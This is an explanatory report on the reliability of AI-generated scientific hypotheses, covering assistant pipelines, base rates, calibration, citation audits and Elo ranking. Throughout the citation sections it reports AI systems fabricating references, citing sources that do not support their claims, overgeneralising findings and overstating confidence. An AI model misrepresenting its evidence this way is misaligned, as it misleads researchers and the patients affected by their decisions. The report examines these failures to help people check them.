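# Reliability of AI-Generated Scientific Hypotheses in High-Stakes Research

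## What an AI-generated hypothesis claims and why errors can be costly

An AI-generated hypothesis is a claim about the world that a computer system proposes and that an observation or experiment could show to be false. Such hypotheses now come from AI research assistants, which run on language models. These assistants search the literature, propose hypotheses and, depending on the design, rank them, plan tests or analyse data. The practice is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson connected separate bodies of literature on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes, and proposed a link that no publication had drawn directly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts this as the classic case of literature-based discovery. It also describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the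 experiments to test them.

Language models can generate hypotheses faster than any laboratory can test them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, gave Google's assistant, Co-Scientist, a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 cancer types to search, which makes 78,200 possible drug-cancer pairs. Hasib, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework*, mapped 83 papers on AI-assisted discovery from 2018 to July 2025 and found that 50 reached the stage of generating hypotheses or ideas and only 16 went on to test them. People will therefore often have to judge an assistant's proposal before anyone has run the experiment.

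### The claims inside one proposal

Suppose an AI assistant returns the hypothesis "approved drug X will slow disease Y", along with a page of reasoning, a dozen references and a suggested experiment in cultured cells. Accepting this whole proposal means accepting at least five claims: that the cited works exist and support what the text attributes to them, that the idea is new, that the mechanism is plausible, that X should be tested before other candidates, and that X slows Y. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own check.

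The references are the easiest part to check. A catalogue search shows whether a cited work exists. Checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it takes longer, because someone has to read it, and a real paper on X in a different disease may provide no support for a claim about Y. Even an accurate list can omit relevant work. Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss important work behind paywalls and that it systematically lacks access to negative results. If a laboratory tried X against Y, saw no effect and never published, checking the references will not reveal it.

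Judging whether a hypothesis is new requires a search of earlier work, and the answer depends on how narrowly the idea is defined. When Co-Scientist proposed the compound KIRA6 for acute myeloid leukaemia, its own review noted that researchers had already explored the compound's target in that disease, though never with KIRA6, and rated the novelty as moderate. That rating seems fair, but it reflects only the literature, and an idea can be new because everyone who considered it saw why it was wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novelty as a judge rates it from novelty that turns out to be valid, and points out that distance from earlier papers shows only that an idea does not duplicate them.

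Researchers usually check a hypothesis's proposed mechanism by asking a specialist or a second language model for an opinion. Some systems do better by building the argument as a path through a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as "drug X inhibits protein P" and "P drives disease Y", so that a reader can inspect every link. Ding and colleagues count this as a stronger signal than free text, but note that the graph is incomplete and that an idea can be new, fit the graph, and still be biologically false. The word "probable" can blur the difference between a plausible hypothesis and a true one. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the prompt for an automated grader of hypotheses defines its "probability" criterion as "How believable the hypotheses sound", given existing knowledge or internal logic. A false hypothesis with a tidy mechanism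 is likely to score higher on that criterion than a true one that contradicts the textbooks.

The claim that a hypothesis should be tested first can't be assessed from the proposal alone, because it depends on the rival candidates, the time and resources each test requires, and the value of a positive result. An unlikely hypothesis that takes a week to test may deserve priority over a strong candidate that takes three years. King considers human scientists still better at choosing questions that are important and not merely tractable. Testability also matters, but Ding and colleagues find that automated checks mostly look at surface form: whether the hypothesis is specific, falsifiable in principle and tied to a measurable outcome. These checks seldom assess whether the system has identified the comparison that would settle the question.

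Showing that the hypothesis is true requires evidence from the world, and how much depends on what "slow disease Y" means. A drug may slow the growth of diseased cells in a dish and do nothing for a patient. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that if selected candidates work under specified laboratory conditions, researchers can say that the system generated candidates with laboratory support in an expert-guided setting, but not yet that it discovered a treatment. Researchers can help assess an assistant in general by withholding recent papers and checking whether it arrives at their findings. A genuinely new proposal has no such paper to check against, so researchers have to test it by experiment.

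### How an assistant arrives at a proposal

Assistants differ in their parts but tend to follow a similar sequence. *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* (Hasib, Jo and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their survey, describes this sequence as exploration, hypothesis generation and then testing, with results feeding back to earlier steps. Co-Scientist is a convenient example because its designers have documented it closely. It consists of several "agents", each a language model with its own instructions and tools.

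A scientist types a research goal and any constraints, and the system turns them into a plan with criteria for a good answer. By default, these criteria include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. One agent then searches the web, summarises what it finds and drafts hypotheses. It may also simulate a debate among experts, or work through a chain of intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true. A reviewing agent discards obviously flawed drafts without searching, checks the rest against the literature, and breaks them down into assumptions and sub-assumptions that it evaluates one at a time. The system then ranks the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs. Another agent rewrites the top-ranked ones by merging ideas, simplifying them or adding support from papers. A summarising agent collects the recurring criticisms and adds them to the instructions for the next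 round, so the system adjusts its output without retraining the underlying model.

Some assistants also analyse data. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how Robin, a system from the research laboratory FutureHouse, searched the literature for a drug candidate for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments and analysed the results. Hasib and colleagues write that current systems still rely on human judgement for problem formulation, context, interpretation, risk assessment and oversight.

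Each step's contribution to reliability depends mainly on whether it adds new information about the disease, as retrieval does and rewriting alone does not. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) derives this limit on rewriting from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory stating that processing a record cannot add information about the thing recorded. Polishing a hypothesis therefore adds no evidence, and neither does a model's grade for the polished text, unless the grader consults an independent source. Co-Scientist's results are consistent with this. When its designers tested the parts of the system separately, they found that giving the reviewing agent a search tool prevented it from inventing hypotheses that looked novel but were implausible. Every agent in that study ran on Gemini 2.0 models, so a misconception in the model could affect the draft,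 the review and the ranking.

### What makes a use high-stakes

Whether a hypothesis is high-stakes depends on what people will do with it, so the same claim about drug X can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The stakes rise with the harm from acting on a false hypothesis, the loss from dropping a true one, and the time it takes to notice the mistake.

Testing X as a drug candidate in a laboratory takes some reagents and a few weeks of work. If the hypothesis is false, researchers will probably find out from the cells or the next experiment. The larger risk at this stage is dropping a drug that would have worked. The laboratory then loses a treatment and may never find out, because it collects no data on a proposal it has dropped.

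In a clinical trial, patients take X, bear its side effects and may forgo something better. Existing drugs have established safety profiles, which lowers the risk, though a profile from one group of patients at one dose may not apply to another. Errors also take longer to detect, since a trial may need years to show that a drug has no benefit. Good results in cells offer limited protection against such errors. Gottweis and colleagues write that even strong laboratory results and favourable reviews from oncologists do not guarantee clinical success, because it also depends on how much of the drug reaches its target in the body, how the body processes it, its effects on other targets, and which patients the trial selects. Robin's developers similarly say that its candidates would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, Nature Asia reports.

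Errors can be hardest to detect in a public-health report. If an agency asks an assistant to summarise the evidence on preventing Y, and the report recommends X to everyone at risk, far more people will take the drug than in any trial. Most of them will be healthy, and there will be no comparison group. If X does nothing, or does slight harm, the error may surface only after years, in statistics that many other causes influence. Wrongly omitting a recommendation is also harmful, because even a small real benefit adds up to a large one across a population.

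### From a passed check to a probability of truth

The positive predictive value is the probability that a proposal is true given that it has passed a check. It depends on both the check and the base rate, which is the share of all proposals of that kind that are true.

In a set of 1,000 proposals with a base rate of 5%, 50 are true and 950 are false. A check that passes 80% of the true proposals and 10% of the false ones will pass 40 true proposals and 95 false ones. Its positive predictive value is therefore 40/135, or about 30%. Most of the proposals that pass are false because there were so many false ones to begin with. At other base rates, the same check gives the following figures.

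| Base rate | True proposals that pass | False proposals that pass | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows the same general effect in software that detects AI-written essays. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human essays has a positive predictive value of about 16% when AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% when AI wrote half. Nobody knows the base rate for AI-generated hypotheses, so the 5% and 1% above are illustrations. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) defines the corresponding quantity as the probability that a hypothesis selected for testing is true, so it depends on how hypotheses are generated and selected. An AI assistant may lower it by proposing bolder hypotheses than a human group would, or raise it by staying close to known results.

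A second measure, the hit rate, is easy to confuse with these. It is the share of tested proposals that test positive. If the check in the example is a laboratory experiment run on all 1,000 proposals, the hit rate is 13.5%. At a base rate of 1%, it is 10.7%. These rates are similar, but a positive result is about four times as likely to be correct in the first pool as in the second. A published hit rate is therefore weak evidence of how many hits are real, unless one also knows how often the test gives a positive result for a false hypothesis.

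At the 5% base rate, lowering the false-pass rate can raise the positive predictive value much more than passing more true proposals. Passing all true proposals instead of 80% would raise it only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the false-pass rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. Kamitani and Shirakawa express the same relation with the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate among true proposals divided by the pass rate among false ones, here 80/10 = 8. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it, so 1 to 19 becomes 8 to 19, or about 30%. If the ratio is 1, passing the check doesn't change the probability that a proposal is true. Checks that reward persuasive writing come close to this. If a reviewer passes 80% of true proposals and 75% of false ones because both read equally well, the positive predictive value is 5.3%, barely above the base rate.

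Their own example is reconstructing, from brain recordings, the image a person is looking at. They suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, as do 90% of spurious ones, for a ratio of about 1.06. If the same reconstructions are instead tested on whether they can be used to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, genuine ones might succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones about 1%, for a ratio of 90.

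A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it is also of the same quality, it would leave 32 true proposals and about 10 false ones, a positive predictive value near 77%. If the second reviewer is the same language model with the same sources, it may well pass the same 95 false proposals, and in the extreme case the positive predictive value stays at 30%.

Whether a 30% chance of being true is good enough depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm from acting on a false proposal and L the loss from dropping a true one. Acting on a proposal is better on average than dropping it when its probability of being true exceeds H/(H + L). At 30%, L must be more than about 2.3 times H. Experiments in cells easily meet this condition because missing a working drug is a far greater loss than wasting a week, and even 7% may suffice. For a recommendation to a whole population,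 H may be as large as L and grows for as long as the error goes unnoticed, so 30% falls well short. The rule assumes that harm and loss can be measured on a single scale, which is contested when different people bear them.

### Stated confidence and the Brier score

An assistant may also attach a confidence to each hypothesis, such as "70% likely to be true". Calibration is how closely these figures match the facts. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Neither tone nor rank can replace a stated figure. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an audit of radiation biology hypotheses from a system named Kosmos, observes that fluent presentation can make a hypothesis seem well founded and mask its uncertainty. A hypothesis can also rank first in a pool where every hypothesis is false.

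The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is one measure of how good the stated probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between each proposal's stated probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the proposal proved true and 0 if it proved false. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In the pool of 1,000, an assistant that gives every proposal a 5% chance scores 0.0475. It is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose among proposals, so a low score is not necessarily a sign of skill when true proposals are rare. An assistant that uses the check, and gives 30% to proposals that passed and 1% to those that failed, scores about 0.038. If it instead gives 90% to those that passed, its score rises to about 0.087, much worse than giving every proposal 5%. The exaggeration doesn't change the ranking, so it wouldn't affect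 someone choosing which candidates to test first, but someone who relied on the 90% figure to enroll patients would be wrong about 70% of the time.

Computing the score requires knowing how each proposal turned out. Weather forecasters learn the outcome by the next morning, but a claim about a drug may take years to check, and the outcome of a proposal that nobody tests remains unknown.

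## Audits of the references and literature behind AI proposals

A reader can check a proposal's references as soon as it arrives, long before anyone learns whether the hypothesis is true. For each reference, the reader needs to know whether the cited work exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the journal has since retracted it (formally withdrawn it because of error or misconduct). The reader also needs to know whether the references as a whole fairly represent what researchers have tried. Auditors have better data on nonexistent references than on the other problems, which are harder to count and probably more common.

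### Fabricated references

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. When a language model writes a reference without looking it up, it predicts likely words, as it does for any other text. The resulting title, authors and journal can all be plausible even if no such paper exists.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for such references in the scientific literature by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed journal articles.

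A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted near matches, so a misspelt title could still pass. The first search matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were non-academic sources or titles the program had extracted badly. A language model filtered out the non-academic items, which left 2.33% unmatched, and a second search with cleaner titles left 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remainder and counted a reference as real if the search returned a matching record or consistent signs that several papers had cited the same title.

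Some real works fail even this search, because of odd formatting or because no catalogue lists them. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often references went unmatched before language models came into wide use, when the failures had ordinary causes, and counted only the excess over that baseline. They did not label any single reference as fabricated. The unmatched rate held roughly steady through late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. This is more plausible because the excess on arXiv was larger in subfields where more authors seemed to write with language models (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI-assisted writing.

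In August 2025, the excess came to about 12,700 references. The team estimated 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025, but this is partly a projection that assumes the trend continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team read a 10% sample of papers and appears to have scaled up the result. In other respects the estimate is probably too low, because the program checked only titles. A real title with invented authors would pass, and so might a fabricated title that several papers had copied from one another.

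The audit covers papers, not the raw output of AI research assistants. The share of fabricated references in that output could be far higher, because people chose many of the papers' references themselves and some authors will have deleted fakes before posting. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. They treat these figures as an upper bound because nobody corrected the models' answers. The rising trend could equally come from more people using the tools, so it does not show that the tools are getting worse.

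Fake references are spread thinly across many papers, which may be the most useful finding for someone assessing a proposal. Most of the growth in unmatched references came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, and very little came from papers full of them. A proposal can therefore contain fake references even if most of its list is correct. If one reference in a list of twelve is fake, a reader who checks three at random will miss it three times out of four. Later screening removes few of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, and that 85.3% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal versions.

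GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and fake citations, examined papers from two leading machine-learning conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS. It lists 100 fabricated references, each confirmed by a person, in 51 or 53 papers (the article gives both numbers), about 1% of those scanned. Some are crude, with authors named "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname", yet at least three reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero's definition is broader than the one Zhao and colleagues use because it includes real papers cited with invented authors. It excludes misspellings and dead links as plausibly human errors. Separating human errors from fabrications takes judgement, and one team whose paper was listed replied that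 the reference was a mistake and supplied the one they had meant. *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, published by The Decoder, points out that GPTZero also uses the analysis to promote its product.

The company's figure for the other conference, ICLR, is much higher. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in 50 of 300 submissions, or one in six. ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 review process allows a rough comparison. The conference used software to compare references with several databases and a web search. The software raised many false alarms, for example over foreign-language papers whose titles had been translated, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organisers then rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication. They rejected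 779 of 19,525 submissions, or 4%, for violations of all kinds, but would have rejected over 3,000 if one in six had contained a fabrication they could confirm. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some of which may have had fake references, and the 300 that GPTZero scanned may not have been typical, so one in six is a poor guide to the conference as a whole.

Fabricated references have also appeared in health policy. In May 2025 a US commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children, which cited more than 500 studies and other sources. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* identified seven that do not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, whom the report credited with a paper on adolescent anxiety, told the reporters she had not written it. Tuquero (2025), in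 *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, divides the seven problem citations differently, into four to nonexistent papers and three that mischaracterised real ones.

The White House blamed formatting and did not say whether anyone had used AI, but there is strong circumstantial evidence that someone did. *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports that some of the web addresses contained the string "oaicite". ChatGPT users have reported the same string in its output.

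A claim with a fabricated reference lacks evidence but may still be true. The report had said that 20–25% of adolescents had symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% had symptoms of depression. When officials later replaced the fake citations, a real source gave 21% and 17%, which fall within those ranges. The report had also said that doctors overprescribe for 25–40% of mild asthma cases, but the new version dropped those numbers.

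### Real references that do not support the claim

An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for. The MAHA report also contained citations of this kind. It cited a review as showing that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine, but one of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that the review had not covered psychotherapy. It cited another study as evidence about screens and sleep in children, but the researcher said the participants were college students.

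AI research assistants that search before they write should fabricate fewer references, because they can copy the title, authors and link from a search result. The model still generates the sentence that cites the reference, and without a step that checks this sentence against the source, the two may disagree. The model may have retrieved only an abstract, combined notes from several papers, or generated the sentence from its training data and then attached a paper on the same topic.

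*AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes an informal test of Consensus, a literature-search assistant. Its author spent several days in 2025 trying to make the tool invent papers. He did not check every citation but caught no fabricated ones, and when he asked for summaries of two of the fake MAHA papers, the tool reported that it could not find them. He then asked about the benefits of a chemotherapy drug for "rectal meningioma", a cancer he had made up. Consensus replied that research was limited because the condition is extremely rare. The answer rested on a false premise, which checking the references would not have revealed.

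Larger audits measure how often cited sources support the claims attached to them. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested search engines and "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and write long reports. It split their answers into single statements and used a language model to compare each statement with its cited sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two other tests. FACT checks whether the page at a cited link supports the claim, and DRACO scores reports written for 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity's search service.

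| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | Whether the cited source supports the statement | 40–80% of citations accurate, depending on the system |
| FACT | Whether the page at the link supports the claim | 78% for OpenAI Deep Research, 94% for Claude with search |
| DRACO | Quality of citations; accuracy of facts | Best system scored 65% and 68% |

The rates are not comparable across rows because the tests use different questions, systems and scoring rules. DeepTRACE covers 2025 models, up to GPT-5, and later models may do better. Even so, the rates of unsupported citations in the first two tests, which range from 6% to 60%, are well above the share of nonexistent references that Zhao and colleagues found in papers.

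Such rates matter more for a hypothesis than for a list of separate facts, because a proposed mechanism is often a series of steps that depend on each other. Suppose an assistant argues in four steps that drug X slows disease Y, with one citation per step, and that citation errors are independent. If 94% of its citations support their steps, all four steps will be supported 78% of the time. At 80%, this falls to 41%, and at 40%, to under 3%. An unsupported step may still be true, but the reader no longer has the stated reason to believe it.

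Assistants that divide work among several agents can introduce errors at more points. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors to the agent responsible. In one case, a "researcher" agent had cited a 1992 shareholder letter in its notes, but the "orchestrator", which assembles the final report, paraphrased the note and dropped the citation. In another, a researcher agent gave an investment figure and a percentage in one sentence and cited a press release that contains only the investment figure. The percentage came from other documents that the agent had read but not cited. In a third case, a claim went beyond the agent's notes, although the cited page did discuss some of the points. This suggests that the model wrote partly from memory.

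*ReportBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's Deep Research correctly summarised a paper on training models to write database queries but credited it to a researcher named Kulkarni, who is not among its authors. The audit also found a research agent citing a web address that did not exist, so searching does not fully prevent fabrication.

Another frequent fault is overgeneralising a source's finding, for instance by turning "X slowed tumour growth in mice" into "X slows tumour growth". *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites research in which language models' summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, and were nearly five times as likely to do so as human summaries. Such a sentence can cite the right paper and give the right direction of effect but still be wrong about patients.

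A quick check can miss all these errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links and on-topic sources may lead readers to trust factually inaccurate citations, especially in fields such as healthcare. Unsupported citations pass a check of only the link and topic nearly as often as sound ones, so passing has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A pilot programme at the University of Melbourne's medical school found the same problem. Keenan reports in *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science* that a team of cancer-genome specialists asked an AI research assistant to list genes associated with particular tumour types and judge which mutations matter for diagnosis and treatment. The assistant returned a clinically sound ranking of cancer-driving genes, but many of its references pointed to unrelated papers. It also made factual errors and sometimes misapplied the rules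 that clinical laboratories use to classify gene variants.

The references did not support the ranking, but specialists could recognise it as sound because they already knew the field. The assistant may have drawn the ranking from its training or from papers it did not cite. A less expert reader would have had only the references to rely on, as would the specialists for a gene they did not already know about. Keenan gives no error counts, so the case shows that this can happen with a current assistant but not how often.

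### Retracted papers

A real reference that supports the claim exactly can still be worthless because the journal has retracted the paper. A model trained on the paper's text before the retraction has no record of the retraction, and the title and abstract may not mention it.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three language models without internet access on 161 high-profile retracted articles, giving them each article's title and abstract. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82% of the articles as not retracted, compared with 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B. When a model correctly identified a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong, even when detailed. A similar check on 34,070 unretracted articles produced only 28 false claims of retraction from titles and abstracts, and 55 from full texts.

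A model's warning about a paper is therefore worth following up, but the lack of a warning is almost no evidence that the paper hasn't been retracted. Chauhan's figures imply that about 2 in 1,000 papers cited from a broad database may be retracted. If the best of Thelwall's three models raises no objection to such a paper, the chance that it is retracted falls only to about 1.6 in 1,000. The true benefit may be smaller, since the models were tested on high-profile cases and their training data presumably contain less about obscure ones.

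Chauhan cites two earlier tests with similar results. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise under suspicion, and never mentioned the problem. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. Those models are now old, and newer ones may recognize more retractions. But a model's training can't cover retractions that came later, so the remedy is to look the paper up. Thelwall's results apply to models that can't or don't do this, and are weak evidence about an assistant that checks every paper against a retraction database.

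Chauhan proposes a score to reward assistants that check for retractions. It equals 1 minus the fraction of supporting citations that are retracted papers cited without a warning. Because retractions are rare, an assistant that cites widely would score about 0.998 without checking anything. The score also counts all citations equally. A proposal with twelve supporting references, one of them retracted and cited without a warning, would score 0.92 whether that paper was background or the only evidence that the drug reaches its target. For high-stakes uses, it is safer to ask which claims would lose their support without the retracted paper.

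### What the published literature leaves out

Even an accurate reference list can mislead if the literature behind it is one-sided. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea in psychology that self-control runs down with use. An assistant asked to propose ways of improving self-control could find the original claim, many follow-up experiments and several review articles, all real and accurately cited. However, a large replication, run in many laboratories to a plan registered in advance, found little support for the effect. If the assistant missed that study, it would propose a hypothesis that researchers had already tested and found weak.

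Chauhan measures this kind of distortion with the "null result gap", written Δ. A null result is a finding of no effect. Let L be the hypotheses in the published literature, let T be those that are true or replicate successfully, and let C(h) = 1 mean that the literature presents hypothesis h as a success. Then:

Δ = Pr[C(h) = 1 | h ∈ L] − Pr[h ∈ T | h ∈ L]

The gap is the share of published hypotheses reported as successful in the literature, minus the share that are actually successful. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that 92% are reported as successful. A large project replicated about 36% of 100 studies, which gives a gap of 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Rougher estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery, where one team reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies, and 0.35 for cancer biology.

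Chauhan calls these order-of-magnitude estimates, and they treat replication as a stand-in for truth. A replication can fail because it was too small or changed something important, and the studies people choose to repeat may not be typical. Chauhan chose the three fields because their replication records are unusually well documented, and expects other fields, such as mathematics, to have much smaller gaps.

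The formula also omits hypotheses that researchers tested but never reported, because both of its terms refer only to published ones. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses and 20 are true. They publish all 20, along with 8 of the 80 failures. The literature then contains 28 hypotheses, all described correctly, so the gap is zero. Yet 71% of the published hypotheses are successes, compared with 20% of those tested. An assistant that learned from this literature would badly overestimate how often such ideas work. The null result gap measures how far published claims are overstated, and the loss of unpublished failures is a separate distortion that may add to it. As direct evidence of this loss, Chauhan cites a study of social-science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results.

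Chauhan also argues that AI research assistants amplify the gap, and assigns a multiplier to each of three stages. Retrieval gets 1.4 because searches favour positive findings, writing gets 1.3 because models turn mixed evidence into a confident story, and automated evaluation gets 1.2 because models that act as judges favour fluent and positive claims. The abstract presents the product, about 2.18, as the factor by which an assistant can amplify the distortion.

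None of the multipliers comes from measurements of an AI research assistant. Chauhan sets them by judgement, drawing on studies of publication bias, summarising and model judges, and describes them as first-order estimates. Lower values of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 multiply to 1.52. The definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation can never show an assistant reducing the distortion, even one designed to seek out failed replications. Chauhan therefore assumes that assistants amplify the gap, and the calculation only provides a guess at how much.

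The paper also uses the same symbol for two versions of the index. The first is the product of the multipliers, 2.18. The second multiplies this product by the gap, giving 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22. Chauhan stresses that the index is not a probability and reads the 1.22 as a sign of "saturation", in which the system has little remaining pressure to represent falsification. But the gap is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so a gap of 0.56 can grow by a factor of at most 1.79. If the share of true hypotheses stays at 36%, an assistant that presented every hypothesis as a success would raise the gap only to 0.64, a factor of 1.14. Neither version of the index therefore measures how much worse an assistant makes the literature's bias.

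Chauhan's qualitative argument is better supported, at least for retrieval. In the McGill test, asking Consensus about the "benefits" of cupping, an alternative therapy, produced a favourable answer, while asking for the "scientific consensus" produced a sceptical one that drew on different papers. A scientist who asks for evidence that X treats Y is using the first kind of wording. DeepTRACE found that deep research tools remained highly one-sided on debated questions, even where they cited their sources thoroughly. Limited access to papers can also restrict what the tools draw on. The Melbourne assistant could not read a number of paywalled journals, and Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers. The tools may also favour well-known researchers. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers containing fabricated references, the real references favoured more productive and more highly cited authors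 than the references in comparable papers did. That is consistent with models recommending well-known work, although the researchers who wrote those papers may have chosen references differently themselves.

### Checking one reference

The following procedure audits a single reference in a proposal, along with the sentence that cites it. All but the first two steps require someone who can understand the paper.

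1. Find the work itself. Search for the exact title, follow the DOI (the permanent link that identifies a publication), and look in the stated volume and issue of the journal. Tuquero did this for the MAHA report's anxiety paper: the title search found nothing, the DOI led to an error page, and the issue contained a different article by different authors. Compare the authors as well. Don't accept another paper's reference list as proof, or a Google Scholar entry that consists only of citations, since Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works there. If nothing turns up, allow for a translated title or an archival source before calling the reference fabricated.
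2. Look for a retraction, correction or expression of concern on the publisher's page and in the Retraction Watch database. Don't rely on a language model's memory.
3. Find the passage in the full text that supports the sentence, and copy it out next to the sentence. If there is no such passage, the citation is unsupported, however relevant the paper.
4. Compare the details: who or what the researchers studied, the dose or exposure, the comparison, the outcome, the size of the effect and the dates. The MAHA report cited one paper for an 800% rise in antipsychotic prescriptions for children between 1993 and 2009, when the paper had found an eight-fold increase from 1995 to 2005.
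5. Delete the reference and see what is left of the argument. If a step in the mechanism depended on it, either find other evidence or mark the step as a guess.
6. Search for the opposite result, using words such as "no effect" or "failed to replicate", and look in trial registries for studies that began but never reported. Models seldom propose that an effect is absent, so this search usually falls to the reader.

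A reference can pass all six steps and still report a false finding, whether through chance in a small sample or undetected fraud. If psychology's replication rate is any guide, this is a larger risk than fabricated references. The procedure also starts with a paper the assistant chose, so it will miss important papers the assistant left out, unless the search for opposite results happens to find them, and it can't detect failures that were never published.

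Checking references one at a time also does not test whether they fit together. One paper may show that X inhibits a protein in liver cells at a high dose, and another that the protein drives disease Y in the brain. A proposal to treat Y with X could cite both papers accurately even if X never reaches the brain.

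## Comparisons of AI rankings with expert judgement

A laboratory can test only a few of the many proposals that have sound references. AI assistants therefore rank their proposals, usually with a model judge, a language model that scores or compares them. Specialists can also rank them, but more slowly. Comparing the two sets of rankings shows how far a model judge can substitute for a specialist, but not whether either picks hypotheses that turn out to be true.

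### How Co-Scientist's tournament works

Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses with Elo ratings, a method from chess that computes a player's strength from wins and losses. Gottweis and colleagues describe a tournament that continues for as long as the system generates ideas:

1. Each new hypothesis enters with a rating of 1,200.
2. A ranking agent chooses two hypotheses to compare. It favours pairs with similar content and gives priority to newcomers and leaders.
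3. The underlying model compares them. For high-ranked pairs it writes out a scientific debate over several turns, focused on novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-ranked pairs get a single-step comparison, which takes less computing. Either way, the model ends by naming the better hypothesis.
4. The winner's rating rises and the loser's falls.
5. The agent that revises the leaders enters each new version as a separate hypothesis. The originals stay in the tournament, and the new version has to win its own matches. A bad revision therefore can't displace a good original unless the judge prefers it.

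The standard Elo formula gives the share of matches that hypothesis A should win against hypothesis B, where R is a rating:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has 1,400 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, E is 1/1.316, or about 76%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, E is A's expected score, and K sets how much one match counts. With K = 32, a common value in chess, and E at about 0.75, A gains about 8 points for beating B but loses about 24 if B wins. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Upsets change the ratings more than expected results do, so after enough matches the ratings settle at values that fit the judge's choices.

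### Why a high rating is not a probability of truth

The 76% means that the judging model will probably prefer A to B about three times in four. It does not measure the chance that A is true. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every hypothesis would leave all the forecasts unchanged. A tournament among 100 false hypotheses still produces a leader, which may have the same rating as the leader of a tournament that includes several true ones, so a rating of 1,400 in one tournament can't be compared with 1,400 in another.

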